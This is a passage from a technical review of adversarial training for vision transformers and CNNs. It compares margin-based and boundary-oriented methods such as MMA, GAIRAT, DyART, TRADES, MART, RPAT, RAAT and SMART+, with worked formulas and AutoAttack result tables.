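- Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, FARE's accuracy stayed at about 54.5% when the budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255. A larger budget that brings no more successes is another of the warning signs of Athalye and colleagues.

Even the complete AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of models with an added input stage. Boytsov (2025) describes a randomised ensemble of this kind that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack adapted to the ensemble. The percentages in the replacement experiment may therefore also be too high. A separate measurement that involves no attack still supports a change in the early layers, since the first block of the robust models produced features unlike those of any layer in the ordinary CLIP.

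These results may conflict less with SAFER than they seem to. Nie and colleagues compare a model before and after adversarial fine-tuning, whereas SAFER's scores show which layers still have large gradients once adversarial training is under way. Both findings could hold if early layers change first and then settle. Sparse fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the CLIP finding. Its search excludes the patch embedding, which keeps its ordinary weights, yet ViT-B became as robust as it did with full training in the same experiment. Changing the patch embedding may be one way to make a transformer robust, but it does not appear to be necessary.

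*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2026) uses gradient path masking to study the route that the attacker's gradient takes through the layers, and identifies the residual path as a major source of information for the attacker. Attention Random Dropping cuts the attention part of the gradient and leaves the residual part intact, so it may weaken the attack less than its drop rate suggests. The residual path cannot be the whole route in a plain ViT, though, because the class token receives patch information only through attention.

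The same study finds that the early layers of adversarially trained ViTs rely more on relations across the whole image than on local ones. It suggests that transformers with built-in CNN-like locality may be poorly suited to adversarial training. It proposes a two-stage training scheme to reduce this mismatch and reports gains in both robustness and generalisation. The mismatch could help explain why ConViT, whose attention starts out local, trained so badly without a warm-up in Mo and colleagues' experiments. But Swin also restricts attention to local windows, and it was the only transformer in their clipping experiment that still trained without gradient clipping.

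## Measurements of how far decision boundaries lie from the data

Robust accuracy measures how many images seem to have a margin larger than the budget, but not how much larger. Researchers have to estimate each image's margin to find the images that lie too close to a boundary or to train on the margins directly.

### Estimating a margin

Suppose a network gives an image $x$ of class $y$ the logits $z_k(x)$. The logit margin is the lead of the correct class over its best rival:

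$$\phi(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x)$$

It is positive when the prediction is correct and zero on the decision boundary. The margin itself is a distance between images:

$$R(x) = \min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to } \phi(\hat{x}) = 0$$

Two images with the same logit margin can lie at very different distances from the decision boundary, because the distance also depends on how fast $\phi$ falls as the pixels change.

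The simplest estimate comes from searching along a straight line. One computes the gradient of the loss at $x$, takes its sign as the direction $d$, and tests $x + \epsilon d$ for growing $\epsilon$ until the label flips. Stepping back and advancing in smaller steps then locates the flip more precisely. For a linear classifier with score $3x_1 - x_2$, this search leads from (0.3, 0.5) to the nearest boundary point in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, (0.2, 0.6). In a deep network, the gradient changes direction along the line, and another direction may reach a boundary sooner, so the distance to the flip is only an upper bound on the margin.

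A cheaper estimate needs no walk. It applies the formula for a linear classifier, with the local gradient in place of the weights:

$$R(x) \approx \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(x)\|_1}$$

This first-order estimate can be too large or too small. If $\phi(x) = 1 - x^2$ for a one-dimensional input, the logit margin at $x = 0.5$ is 0.75 and the slope is −1, so the estimate is 0.75, but the boundary is at $x = 1$, only 0.5 away. If $\phi(x) = e^{-x} - 0.1$, the estimate at $x = 0$ is 0.9, but the true distance is about 2.3. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) also point out that training on this estimate takes a lot of computation, because its gradient requires second derivatives of the network.

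FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, repeats the linear estimate. It moves to the estimated boundary and computes a new linear approximation there, keeping a bias towards the original image. With enough iterations, it reliably finds a boundary point that is the closest in its neighbourhood, although a closer one may exist elsewhere. Each iteration requires a linear approximation for every rival class, so computation grows with the number of classes.

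### Transformers with distant boundaries and low confidence

Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, used the straight-line walk to compare ViT-B/16 and Swin-T with two CNNs, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. All four had ordinary training on ImageNet.

The transformers were underconfident, meaning that their predictions were right more often than the predicted probabilities implied, while the CNNs were overconfident. The distance to the decision boundary was greater for the transformers, even though one would expect a less confident model to have boundaries closer to the data. Kim and colleagues showed the distances for the ImageNet validation images, and their averages at each level of confidence, only as plots, so the difference is hard to quantify exactly.

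To explain it, they moved each image along the attack direction in 50 equal steps, up to a total change of 0.05 per pixel value (about 13 brightness levels). After each step they recorded the vector $z^{(n)}$ that the network passes to its final layer, and measured the angle between successive movements of this vector:

$$\theta^{(n)} = \arccos \frac{d^{(n)} \cdot d^{(n+1)}}{\|d^{(n)}\|\,\|d^{(n+1)}\|}, \qquad d^{(n)} = z^{(n)} - z^{(n-1)}$$

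If the network responds linearly to the change in the pixels, every angle is zero. The angles stayed small in the two CNNs. In the transformers, the images fell into two groups. In one group, the angles were large during the first steps and then shrank, so the output followed a curve before it straightened out. These images lay further from the boundary than the others.

Kim and colleagues then measured how much each kind of layer adds to the first angle. The averages, converted to degrees:

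| Component | ResNet50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T (CNN) | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-Ti with a CNN teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-attention | – | 40 | – | 44 | 38 |
| Layer normalisation | – | 23 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| Activation function | 19 | 43 | 42 | 46 | 41 |

A convolution's output for an image plus a perturbation is the sum of its outputs for each. Self-attention, however, multiplies the input by itself. In the simplest case, where a single number $x$ is both query and key, adding a perturbation $p$ changes the score from $x^2$ to $x^2 + 2xp + p^2$, which is nonlinear in $p$.

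Self-attention is not the only cause, however. ConvNeXt-T has no attention, but it shares its activation function and layer normalisation with the transformers and behaved like them. DeiT-Ti trained with a CNN as teacher tended to behave like a CNN, with overconfident predictions and closer boundaries. The curvature therefore depends on particular components and on the training method, and the distinction between transformers and CNNs is less clear than the paper's title suggests.

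### Why the long walk does not stop PGD

The straight-line walk follows a gradient computed at a single point, but the transformer's gradient changes soon after that point, so the direction becomes outdated. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step and can adjust its direction. It can therefore reach a decision boundary even when the boundary is far away along the first attack direction.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence of nearby boundaries. They added random noise to each image, computed the attack direction at the noisy image, and moved from there in that direction. For Swin-T, the distance to a boundary became much shorter. But the noise changed a typical pixel value by 0.05, or 13 brightness levels, about three times the usual ImageNet perturbation budget. ViT-B/16 needed noise of 0.20 to leave the curved region. The experiment therefore shows that a boundary lies close to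 the noisy image, but gives only indirect evidence that one lies close to the original.

They also ran a ten-step iterative FGSM attack, which is essentially PGD without a random start. The transformers kept a higher accuracy than the CNNs, and images with a large first angle were misclassified least often. However, the perturbation budgets were only 0.001 and 0.002, about one sixteenth and one eighth of 4/255. Shao and colleagues found a similar advantage for transformers at 0.001, but it disappeared at larger budgets.

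Curvature probably acts as mild gradient masking, which would help explain why the Swin-S that Shao and colleagues tested looked far more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack.

### A budget or a weight for each image

Plain adversarial training uses the same budget for every image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed in *MMA Training* that this maximises either a lower or an upper bound on the margins. Their max-margin adversarial (MMA) training instead sets each image's budget to its current margin. For example, it perturbs an image with a margin of 3/255 by 3/255, and increases the perturbation as the margin grows.

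MMA minimises the cross-entropy loss at the boundary point closest to a training example. The correct class and another class have equal scores at that point, so lowering the loss makes the network classify it correctly and moves the boundary further from the example.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT, 2020) keeps the perturbation budget fixed and weights each image by the smallest number of PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify it. Images that need fewer steps get more weight. The argument is that a model trained on high-loss examples learns to prevent them, so the loss alone no longer gives vulnerable images enough weight.

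GAIRAT scales the weights so that they average 1. Raw weights of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, become 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that all weights are 1 at first because GAIRAT starts with a period of regular adversarial training.

The number of PGD steps needed to cross the decision boundary is a crude measure of the boundary's distance from an image. With steps of 2 brightness levels, images with margins of 2.1 and 3.9 levels both need two steps, even if PGD takes the most direct path. When the path bends, the count rises although the margin stays the same.

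Xu and colleagues compared both methods with plain adversarial training and TRADES on CIFAR-10. They used a large CNN, WideResNet-28-10, and tuned each method for the best robust accuracy at 8/255. The table also includes DyART, their own method. Accuracies are in per cent, and those under attack are for AutoAttack:

| Method | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
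| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 76.72 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 7.55 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

At 8/255, MMA was 9 points less robust than plain adversarial training, and GAIRAT was 15 points less robust. GAIRAT had the highest clean accuracy, but MMA did worse than plain adversarial training in every column. Treating images near the boundary differently may still be a sound idea, but these two methods left the model easier to attack than plain adversarial training did.

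### How fast the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether a training update really moves the boundary away from the images that need it. They defined the speed of the boundary relative to an image $x_i$ as the rate at which the image's margin changes. With $\hat{x}_i$ as the closest boundary point, $\theta$ as the weights and $\theta'(t)$ as the rate at which training changes them, the speed is

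$$s(x_i,t) = \frac{d}{dt}R(x_i,t) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}_i,\theta)\cdot\theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}_i,\theta)\|_1}$$

The numerator is the rate at which the update raises the logit margin at the old boundary point. Dividing by the slope in pixel space converts this into a distance. A positive speed means the image is becoming more robust.

In the linear classifier example, the weights are 3 and −1, the input (0.3, 0.5) has a margin of 0.1, and the closest boundary point is (0.2, 0.6). If training raises the first weight at a rate of 1, the score at the boundary point rises at a rate of 0.2. The absolute weights sum to 4, so the boundary moves away from the input at a speed of 0.2/4 = 0.05. Raising the weight from 3 to 3.1 should therefore increase the margin by about 0.005, and direct calculation gives a new margin of 0.105 to three decimal places.

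An input of the other class at (0.1, 0.7) also has a margin of 0.1 and the same closest boundary point. For this input, the same update has a speed of −0.05, because moving the boundary away from the first input moves it towards this one.

Xu and colleagues measured how often adversarial training moves the decision boundary towards the images it trains on. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, starting from two partly trained models. One had 85% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and the other had 75% clean accuracy and 42% under PGD-20. They ran a single update on one batch for each model and used FAB to find the closest boundary points. Among the images in the batch with a margin below 8/255, the boundary moved towards 28.8% on the first model and 29.4% on the second.

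That share is surprisingly large, but it is measured over single updates, and an image that loses margin in one update may regain it in the next. Xu and colleagues also scaled the speeds to a maximum of 1, so the speeds don't show how large the losses were. FAB may also have missed a closer boundary point, in which case the formula describes a different part of the boundary.

### Training on the margin itself

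Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), the proposed remedy, adds a cost for small margins to the ordinary loss on clean images:

$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} \;\text{ if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The loss falls as the margin grows, and falls fastest at the smallest margins, so an update reduces it most by enlarging those margins. Images with margins larger than $r_0$ don't contribute to the loss.

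Minimising this loss requires the gradient of a margin with respect to the weights, which can be derived in the same way as the speed formula. Xu and colleagues note that MMA treats the pixel-space slope in the denominator as a constant and so does not properly follow the margin's gradient.

Running FAB on every training image would be too slow. DyART replaces the best rival's logit with a smooth maximum over all rivals:

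$$\Phi(x) = z_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{k\ne y} e^{\beta z_k(x)}$$

The smooth maximum is never smaller than the true maximum, so this soft boundary lies slightly closer to the image than the real boundary. With ten classes and $\beta$ = 5, the logit margin on the soft boundary is at most ln(9)/5 = 0.44. Finding the closest soft boundary point takes 20 iterations, and the amount of computation in each no longer depends on the number of classes. The method requires a model that already classifies many images correctly, so training starts with ten epochs on clean images.

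In the single-update experiment on the first model, most images had margins below 4/255. DyART reduced the share of these images with a negative speed from 29.2% to 15.3%.

The gain in robust accuracy was smaller. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DyART's robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher than that of plain adversarial training and 0.4 points higher than that of TRADES, with standard deviations of up to 0.2. Its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher than that of TRADES, but TRADES was more robust at 16/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with DyART reached 49.71% clean accuracy and 18.02% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 48.09% and 16.46% for plain adversarial training.

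DyART's success more likely comes from the cut-off, the clean loss and the correct gradient than from favouring the smallest margins. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is 3 and the cut-off $r_0$ is 16/255, or 0.063. The slope of the cost, $e^{-\alpha R}$, is 1 at a margin of zero and 0.83 at the cut-off. Apart from the factor for the pixel-space slope, an image right on the boundary therefore counts only about 1.2 times as much as one with a margin of nearly 16/255. Training at the closest boundary point cannot fully explain the success either, since MMA does that too.

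### Whether failures are already learned well enough

GAIRAT and related methods are based on the assumption that a model fails on hard adversarial examples because it has not learned them well enough. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, dispute this. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked the test images with PGD-20, and measured the mean squared error between the clean and adversarial logits. The logits moved less for the attacks that succeeded than for those that failed. Models trained on clean or randomly perturbed images and tested with random noise showed the opposite pattern. Tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with different CNNs gave similar results.

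Wang and Liu interpret a small movement as a sign that the model has learned the example well, perhaps too well. They think the model treats the perturbation as noise, and the example no longer helps improve the boundary's position.

However, the measurement has a simpler explanation. Images with a small logit margin flip after a small movement, so successful attacks should show smaller movements on average. For example, an attack that changes an image's logits from (1.0, 0.8) to (0.8, 1.0) flips the label with a mean squared error of 0.04, while a change from (6, 1) to (4, 2) on another image has an error of 2.5 and leaves the prediction correct. Wang and Liu also sorted the images only by the prediction after the attack, so the misclassified group includes images that the model already got wrong, which need no movement at all. The result is consistent with the boundary lying close to these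 images, but it does not show that too much learning put it there.

Their remedy, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), asks the logits to change evenly along the path from the clean image $x$ to the adversarial image $x'$. With $\tilde{x}$ as the midpoint, it adds this penalty to the cross-entropy on the adversarial image:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{z(\tilde{x})-z(x)}{0.5},\;\frac{z(x')-z(\tilde{x})}{0.5}\right)$$

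If a logit falls from 5 to 4.5 at the midpoint and then to 2, the rates of change over the two halves are −1 and −5, and their squared difference is 16. If the midpoint value is 3.5, both rates are −3 and the penalty is zero. TRADES would penalise the overall change in the prediction in both cases, whereas RPAT penalises only the unevenness.

Wang and Liu added RPAT to four existing methods on three datasets, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Clean accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons and AutoAttack accuracy in 10, though most changes in robust accuracy were below 1 percentage point. Using other similarity measures or features from earlier layers in the penalty gave nearly the same results. The improvement is modest but fairly consistent, and it could be real even if the explanation for it is wrong.

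### Changing the budget near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested the importance of images near the boundary more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and identified "boundary samples", the correctly classified images that a weak attack with a tenth of that budget can make the model misclassify. They then reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero for these images only.

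Wang, Ye and colleagues concluded that how strongly one perturbs or weights the boundary samples makes little difference to robustness. Reducing the perturbation strength or weight for these samples hardly changed robust accuracy, and an appropriate perturbation improved clean accuracy. The same reductions for all the other correctly classified images severely damaged robustness.

There are probably far fewer boundary samples than other images, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. In the results of Xu and colleagues, the accuracy of a model trained with plain adversarial training was 6.6 points lower under an attack at 2/255 than on clean images. If the margins of the images that account for this drop are evenly spread, about 2.6% of test images have a margin below 0.8/255. That figure comes from a different CNN, and the share among training images will differ, especially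 early in training. But if boundary samples are nearly this rare, changing them could hardly affect the robustness of the whole model. A fairer control would reduce the perturbation for a random selection of the other images, equal in number to the boundary samples.

The experiment also does not show what happens to images with margins between 0.8/255 and 8/255. These are far more numerous, and GAIRAT's weights and DyART's cost function also cover them.

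Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) turns the finding into a method. It trains at a tenth of the budget on every image that the model misclassifies under the weak attack, including images that the model already gets wrong without an attack. Only images that withstand the weak attack get the full budget. It also makes two augmented copies of each image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, attacks both, and compares the prediction for a mixture of the adversarial copies with the same mixture of the clean predictions:

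$$\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\beta x'_1 + (1-\beta)x'_2)\,\big\|\,\beta\,p(x_1) + (1-\beta)\,p(x_2)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This term applies only to images that the model classifies correctly. Each update takes more computation because the method attacks two copies and also runs the weak attack.

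The CIFAR-10 results of RPAT and RAAT at 8/255, in per cent, all from CNNs:

| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 82.92 | 46.74 |
| ResNet-18 | Plain + RPAT | 83.20 | 48.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Consistency-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 |
| ResNet-18 | Consistency-AT + RPAT | 84.12 | 48.98 |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 |
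| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT + RPAT | 82.63 | 51.00 |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT + RAAT | 82.76 | 51.65 |

Consistency-AT is an older method that also compares two attacked copies of each image. ReBAT is a stronger training recipe that averages weights over time. RAAT improved on plain adversarial training by 1.2 points under AutoAttack, but its lead over Consistency-AT was only 0.2 points, about one standard deviation. RPAT combined with Consistency-AT did better than both RAAT and Consistency-AT alone.

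When each was added to ReBAT, RAAT scored 0.65 points higher than RPAT. Wang, Ye and colleagues report a 0.9-point lead because they list RPAT at 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy, slightly below the figures Wang and Liu published.

### Margin methods on transformers

The accuracies above for MMA, GAIRAT, DyART, RPAT and RAAT all come from CNNs. The transformers that Kim and colleagues measured had only standard training, and adversarial training may change or remove their curvature.

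If the bending persists after adversarial training, it could interfere with methods that depend on an estimated margin. GAIRAT would count the extra PGD steps along a bent path as distance and give too little weight to images whose boundary is close but hard to find. DyART searches by repeated linear approximation, so it might need more than 20 iterations to find the closest point. The effect on RPAT would differ because its penalty directly targets an uneven response along the attack path. The penalty would have more unevenness to correct on a transformer, and correcting it might help the training attack find nearby boundaries. Measuring the angles $\theta^{(n)}$ on an adversarially trained ViT would take little compute and would help show whether these effects matter.

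## Trials of boundary-oriented losses on transformers

Unlike MMA, GAIRAT and DyART, the TRADES and MART losses have results on transformers, several of them under AutoAttack. TRADES adds a penalty for changed predictions to the clean loss. MART starts from plain adversarial training instead, so its cross-entropy term uses the adversarial image $x'$. With $p_k(x)$ as the probability of class $k$, the MART loss for one image is

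$$-\log p_y(x') \;-\; \log\big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The second term lowers the probability of the strongest wrong class. The last term is the TRADES penalty, multiplied by one minus the probability that the model gives the correct class on the clean image. In the earlier example, with probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) for the clean image and (0.55, 0.45) for the adversarial one, MART multiplies the divergence of 0.138 by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the model had given the correct class a probability of 0.3, the factor would be 0.7. The penalty thus puts the most weight on images that the model gets wrong even without an attack.

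### TRADES and MART at a budget of 8/255

Three groups have trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART, and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Mo and colleagues used the smallest versions of DeiT, ConViT and Swin. Liu and colleagues followed their settings with DeiT-S, ConViT-B and ViT-B. Wang and colleagues trained another ViT-B, which is in the last row. The results without warm-ups, in per cent:

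| Model | Plain, clean | Plain, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | MART, clean | MART, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 75.46 | 43.62 | 78.70 | 46.25 | 71.70 | 44.34 |
| ConViT-Ti | 53.09 | 29.65 | 77.70 | 44.65 | 63.68 | 37.62 |
| Swin-Ti | 79.34 | 43.98 | 79.41 | 45.74 | 75.19 | 44.54 |
| DeiT-S | 81.36 | 47.28 | 82.32 | 49.07 | 76.77 | 47.06 |
| ConViT-B | 61.47 | 34.07 | 82.75 | 49.61 | 63.61 | 37.08 |
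| ViT-B | 83.07 | 48.99 | 83.45 | 49.76 | 77.05 | 47.95 |
| ViT-B (Wang) | 85.04 | 41.16 | 86.24 | 41.38 | 75.91 | 44.73 |

TRADES beat plain adversarial training on every model, apparently without loss of clean accuracy. However, Mo and colleagues used CutMix and Mixup for plain adversarial training but not for TRADES and MART, to stay close to the original papers. Liu and colleagues mention only cropping and flipping, but they probably used CutMix and Mixup too, since their results for plain adversarial training are within 0.15 points of the earlier runs with these augmentations.

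The gradient-clipping experiment of Mo and colleagues is a better baseline because it used plain training with only light augmentation. If the TRADES runs of Liu and colleagues also used light augmentation, TRADES raised robust accuracy over this baseline by 1.4 points on ViT-B and 1.8 on DeiT-S, and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points on both. The augmentation is therefore probably why TRADES does not appear to lower clean accuracy in the table.

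On DeiT-Ti, MART appeared about as robust as TRADES under PGD-20, with 49.52% accuracy compared with 49.63%. Under AutoAttack, it was 2 points behind.

### Why TRADES rescues ConViT

The largest gains in the table are on the two ConViT models, which underfit with plain adversarial training. Augmentation can't fully explain these gains, because Mo and colleagues trained ConViT-Ti with TRADES and MART under the same light augmentation, and the MART model still did badly.

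The clean cross-entropy term in TRADES is a more likely reason for its benefit on ConViT. Plain adversarial training and MART fit the labels only on attacked images, which ConViT learns poorly from at first. TRADES also fits the labels on clean images, so the model can make progress before it is robust. The warm-ups of Mo and colleagues have a similar effect because they weaken the attack in the first epochs. Most of the benefit of TRADES on ConViT may therefore come from stabilising training rather than from placing the boundary better.

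If so, the advantage should shrink once every run has a warm-up. These are the CIFAR-10 results with both warm-ups, in per cent:

| Model | Plain, clean | Plain, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | MART, clean | MART, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 79.60 | 45.99 | 80.24 | 47.02 | 74.89 | 45.97 |
| ConViT-Ti | 80.28 | 45.42 | 80.02 | 46.75 | – | – |
| Swin-Ti | 82.63 | 45.31 | 80.71 | 46.36 | 77.37 | 45.28 |
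| DeiT-S | 83.08 | 47.92 | 82.81 | 49.40 | 78.43 | 47.94 |
| ConViT-B | 85.21 | 49.01 | 83.51 | 50.11 | 80.32 | 48.35 |
| ViT-B | 84.64 | 49.67 | 83.91 | 50.56 | 78.75 | 49.01 |

The table omits MART on ConViT-Ti because the published figures are identical to those for DeiT-Ti on clean images and under all four attacks, almost certainly because of a copying error.

The gain from TRADES is now nearly the same for all six models, between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Its effect on clean accuracy ranges from −1.9 to +0.6 points. MART does not improve robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 6 points. The comparison slightly favours plain training in the first three rows, because Mo and colleagues tuned the warm-up length for plain training but fixed it at ten epochs for the other two losses.

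The warm-ups raised DeiT-Ti's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points with TRADES and 1.6 with MART. When Liu and colleagues also averaged the weights between epochs, the lead of TRADES over plain training shrank further, to between 0.3 and 0.8 points, so the choice of loss seems to matter less as the rest of the recipe improves.

On Imagenette, TRADES with warm-ups scored from 1.2 points lower to 0.2 points higher than plain training with warm-ups. The sampling error is about 4 points, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the small gain on CIFAR-10.

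TRADES helps CNNs somewhat more than transformers, and robust overfitting may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each loss and found that, from the best checkpoint to the last, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 5.0 points with plain training, 3.8 with MART and 1.2 with TRADES. TRADES was 1.7 points ahead of plain training at the best checkpoint and 5.4 points ahead at the last. Transformers show little sign of robust overfitting in the usual 40-epoch runs, so TRADES has less overfitting to reduce.

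### A case where MART came first

The ViT-B trained by Wang and colleagues is the exception. MART raised its AutoAttack accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 9 points, while TRADES changed its robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, their plain baseline is weak, and even their MART model is 3 points less robust than the other ViT-B trained with MART. MART may therefore have made up for a weakness in their training recipe.

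The gain also disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained fewer weights. With sparse fine-tuning, AutoAttack accuracy was 0.6 points lower for TRADES than for plain training, and 1.1 points lower for MART. With LoRA, both were 0.6 points lower. They suggest that MART's weighting of individual images works best when all the model's weights can change, but they did not test this.

TRADES also increased clean accuracy in all of these settings, most of all with LoRA, from 79.51% to 86.26%. This is consistent with a small penalty weight $\beta$, which favours the clean loss. Two groups that both report "TRADES" results can have trained for quite different trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness if they used different values of $\beta$.

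*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) notes that some researchers fine-tune pre-trained models with plain adversarial training and others with TRADES, and that earlier evidence for TRADES came from models trained from random weights. Its comparison isolates the effect of the loss by using the same attack for both, ten-step APGD on the cross-entropy loss at 4/255. The original TRADES uses a different attack, which maximizes the divergence between the model's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs.

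### Stabilising training on MobileViT

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains in *Integrated Robust Optimization for Lightweight Transformer Models in Low-Resource Scenarios*. They combined stabilised training with boundary-oriented losses on MobileViT, a small model for phones that mixes convolutions with self-attention. Its three versions, MobileViT-s, -xs and -xxs, have about 5.5, 2.3 and 1.2 million parameters.

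All three models began with ordinary training on ImageNet-1K. Before any adversarial training, PGD at 8/255 reduced their accuracy to 0% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. FGSM reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17.3% for MobileViT-s and 20.9% for a plain ViT of about the same size.

For adversarial training, Huang and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255, an attack step size of 2/255 and the SGD optimiser. Training was unstable at first, with exploding gradients, sudden jumps in the loss and overfitting. They applied gradient clipping to every model, then two more measures.

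Gradual unfreezing starts with every layer frozen except the last, then makes the others trainable one at a time, from the output back towards the input. Researchers first used it to fine-tune language models. It protects the pre-trained layers while the new output layer, which starts with random weights, is still producing poor gradients. Layers near the input also spend fewer epochs adapting to the new training set, which may limit overfitting. SAFER instead trains the whole model first and freezes most of it later.

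The dynamic learning rate starts small, rises to a set value and then follows a cosine curve down. Such a curve falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. Huang and colleagues report results with this schedule only for MobileViT-s. Accuracy under attack, in per cent:

| Model | Training | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-s | Clipping | 40.32 | 44.54 |
| MobileViT-s | Clipping + unfreezing | 42.78 | 47.22 |
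| MobileViT-s | Clipping + unfreezing + learning rate | 43.14 | 47.59 |
| MobileViT-xs | Clipping | 37.58 | 42.20 |
| MobileViT-xs | Clipping + unfreezing | 39.71 | 43.14 |
| MobileViT-xxs | Clipping | 35.41 | 37.94 |
| MobileViT-xxs | Clipping + unfreezing | 38.39 | 39.02 |

Under PGD-10, unfreezing added 2.7 points on MobileViT-s but only about 1 point on the smaller models, and the learning-rate schedule added 0.4. The runs were not repeated, and the sampling error with 10,000 test images is about 1 point, so only the gain on MobileViT-s clearly exceeds the noise. Every run used clipping, so the experiment does not show whether MobileViT needs it.

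Accuracy is lower under FGSM than under PGD-10 in every row. If both columns describe the same model, the one-step attack did more damage than the ten-step attack, which Athalye and colleagues listed as a warning sign of a broken attack. The columns may instead describe two models, one trained and tested with FGSM and the other with PGD, in which case they are not comparable.

The baseline is otherwise believable. DeiT-Ti, which has about as many parameters as MobileViT-s, reached 48.10% accuracy under PGD-20 with plain adversarial training, close to MobileViT-s's 47.59% under PGD-10.

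Huang and colleagues also report that a faster data-loading library cut an epoch of PGD-10 training from 90 to 45 minutes. But in their timing test, the library saved only about 27 seconds per pass through the data, so something else must have changed as well.

### How SMART+ works

SMART is a method for fine-tuning language models without overfitting. Huang and colleagues adapted it to images and called their version SMART+. It combines a smoothness regulariser with a limit on how far the model's predictions can move in one update.

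The regulariser adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $L(\theta)$ on clean images:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda_s R_s(\theta), \qquad R_s(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_p\le\epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ stands for the predicted probabilities, and $\ell_s$ is a symmetric divergence:

$$\ell_s(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

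This symmetric penalty is almost the same as the TRADES penalty, which uses only one of the two KL terms. For the example predictions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.45), it is about 0.30, roughly twice the TRADES penalty, so with half the weight it would affect this image in much the same way.

The second part, the Bregman proximal step, is what really distinguishes the method from TRADES. Each update minimises the regularised loss, here $F(\theta)$, plus a penalty for moving away from the previous model $\theta_t$:

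$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\mu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta_t)\big)$$

The penalty depends on the predictions for clean images and not directly on the weights. If an update changes the prediction for an image from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.55, 0.45), the penalty adds $0.30\mu$ to that image's loss. A large change in the weights adds nothing if all predictions stay the same. The penalty is meant to preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

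SMART+ replaces the previous model in this penalty with a moving average of earlier models. With $m$ as the momentum, the average is

$$\tilde\theta_t=(1-m)\,\theta_t+m\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}$$

Huang and colleagues set $m$ to 0.9, so the average moves a tenth of the way towards the new weights after each update. In the published algorithm, each round also starts from the average, so the method resembles the parameter interpolation of Liu and colleagues, but it averages after every batch instead of every epoch.

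The algorithm would be hard to reproduce from its description:

- The number of iterations, $T$, counts the weight updates in the algorithm but the attack steps in the experiments.
- The attack compares each noisy image with all the noisy images in the batch, whereas the regulariser compares it with its own clean version.
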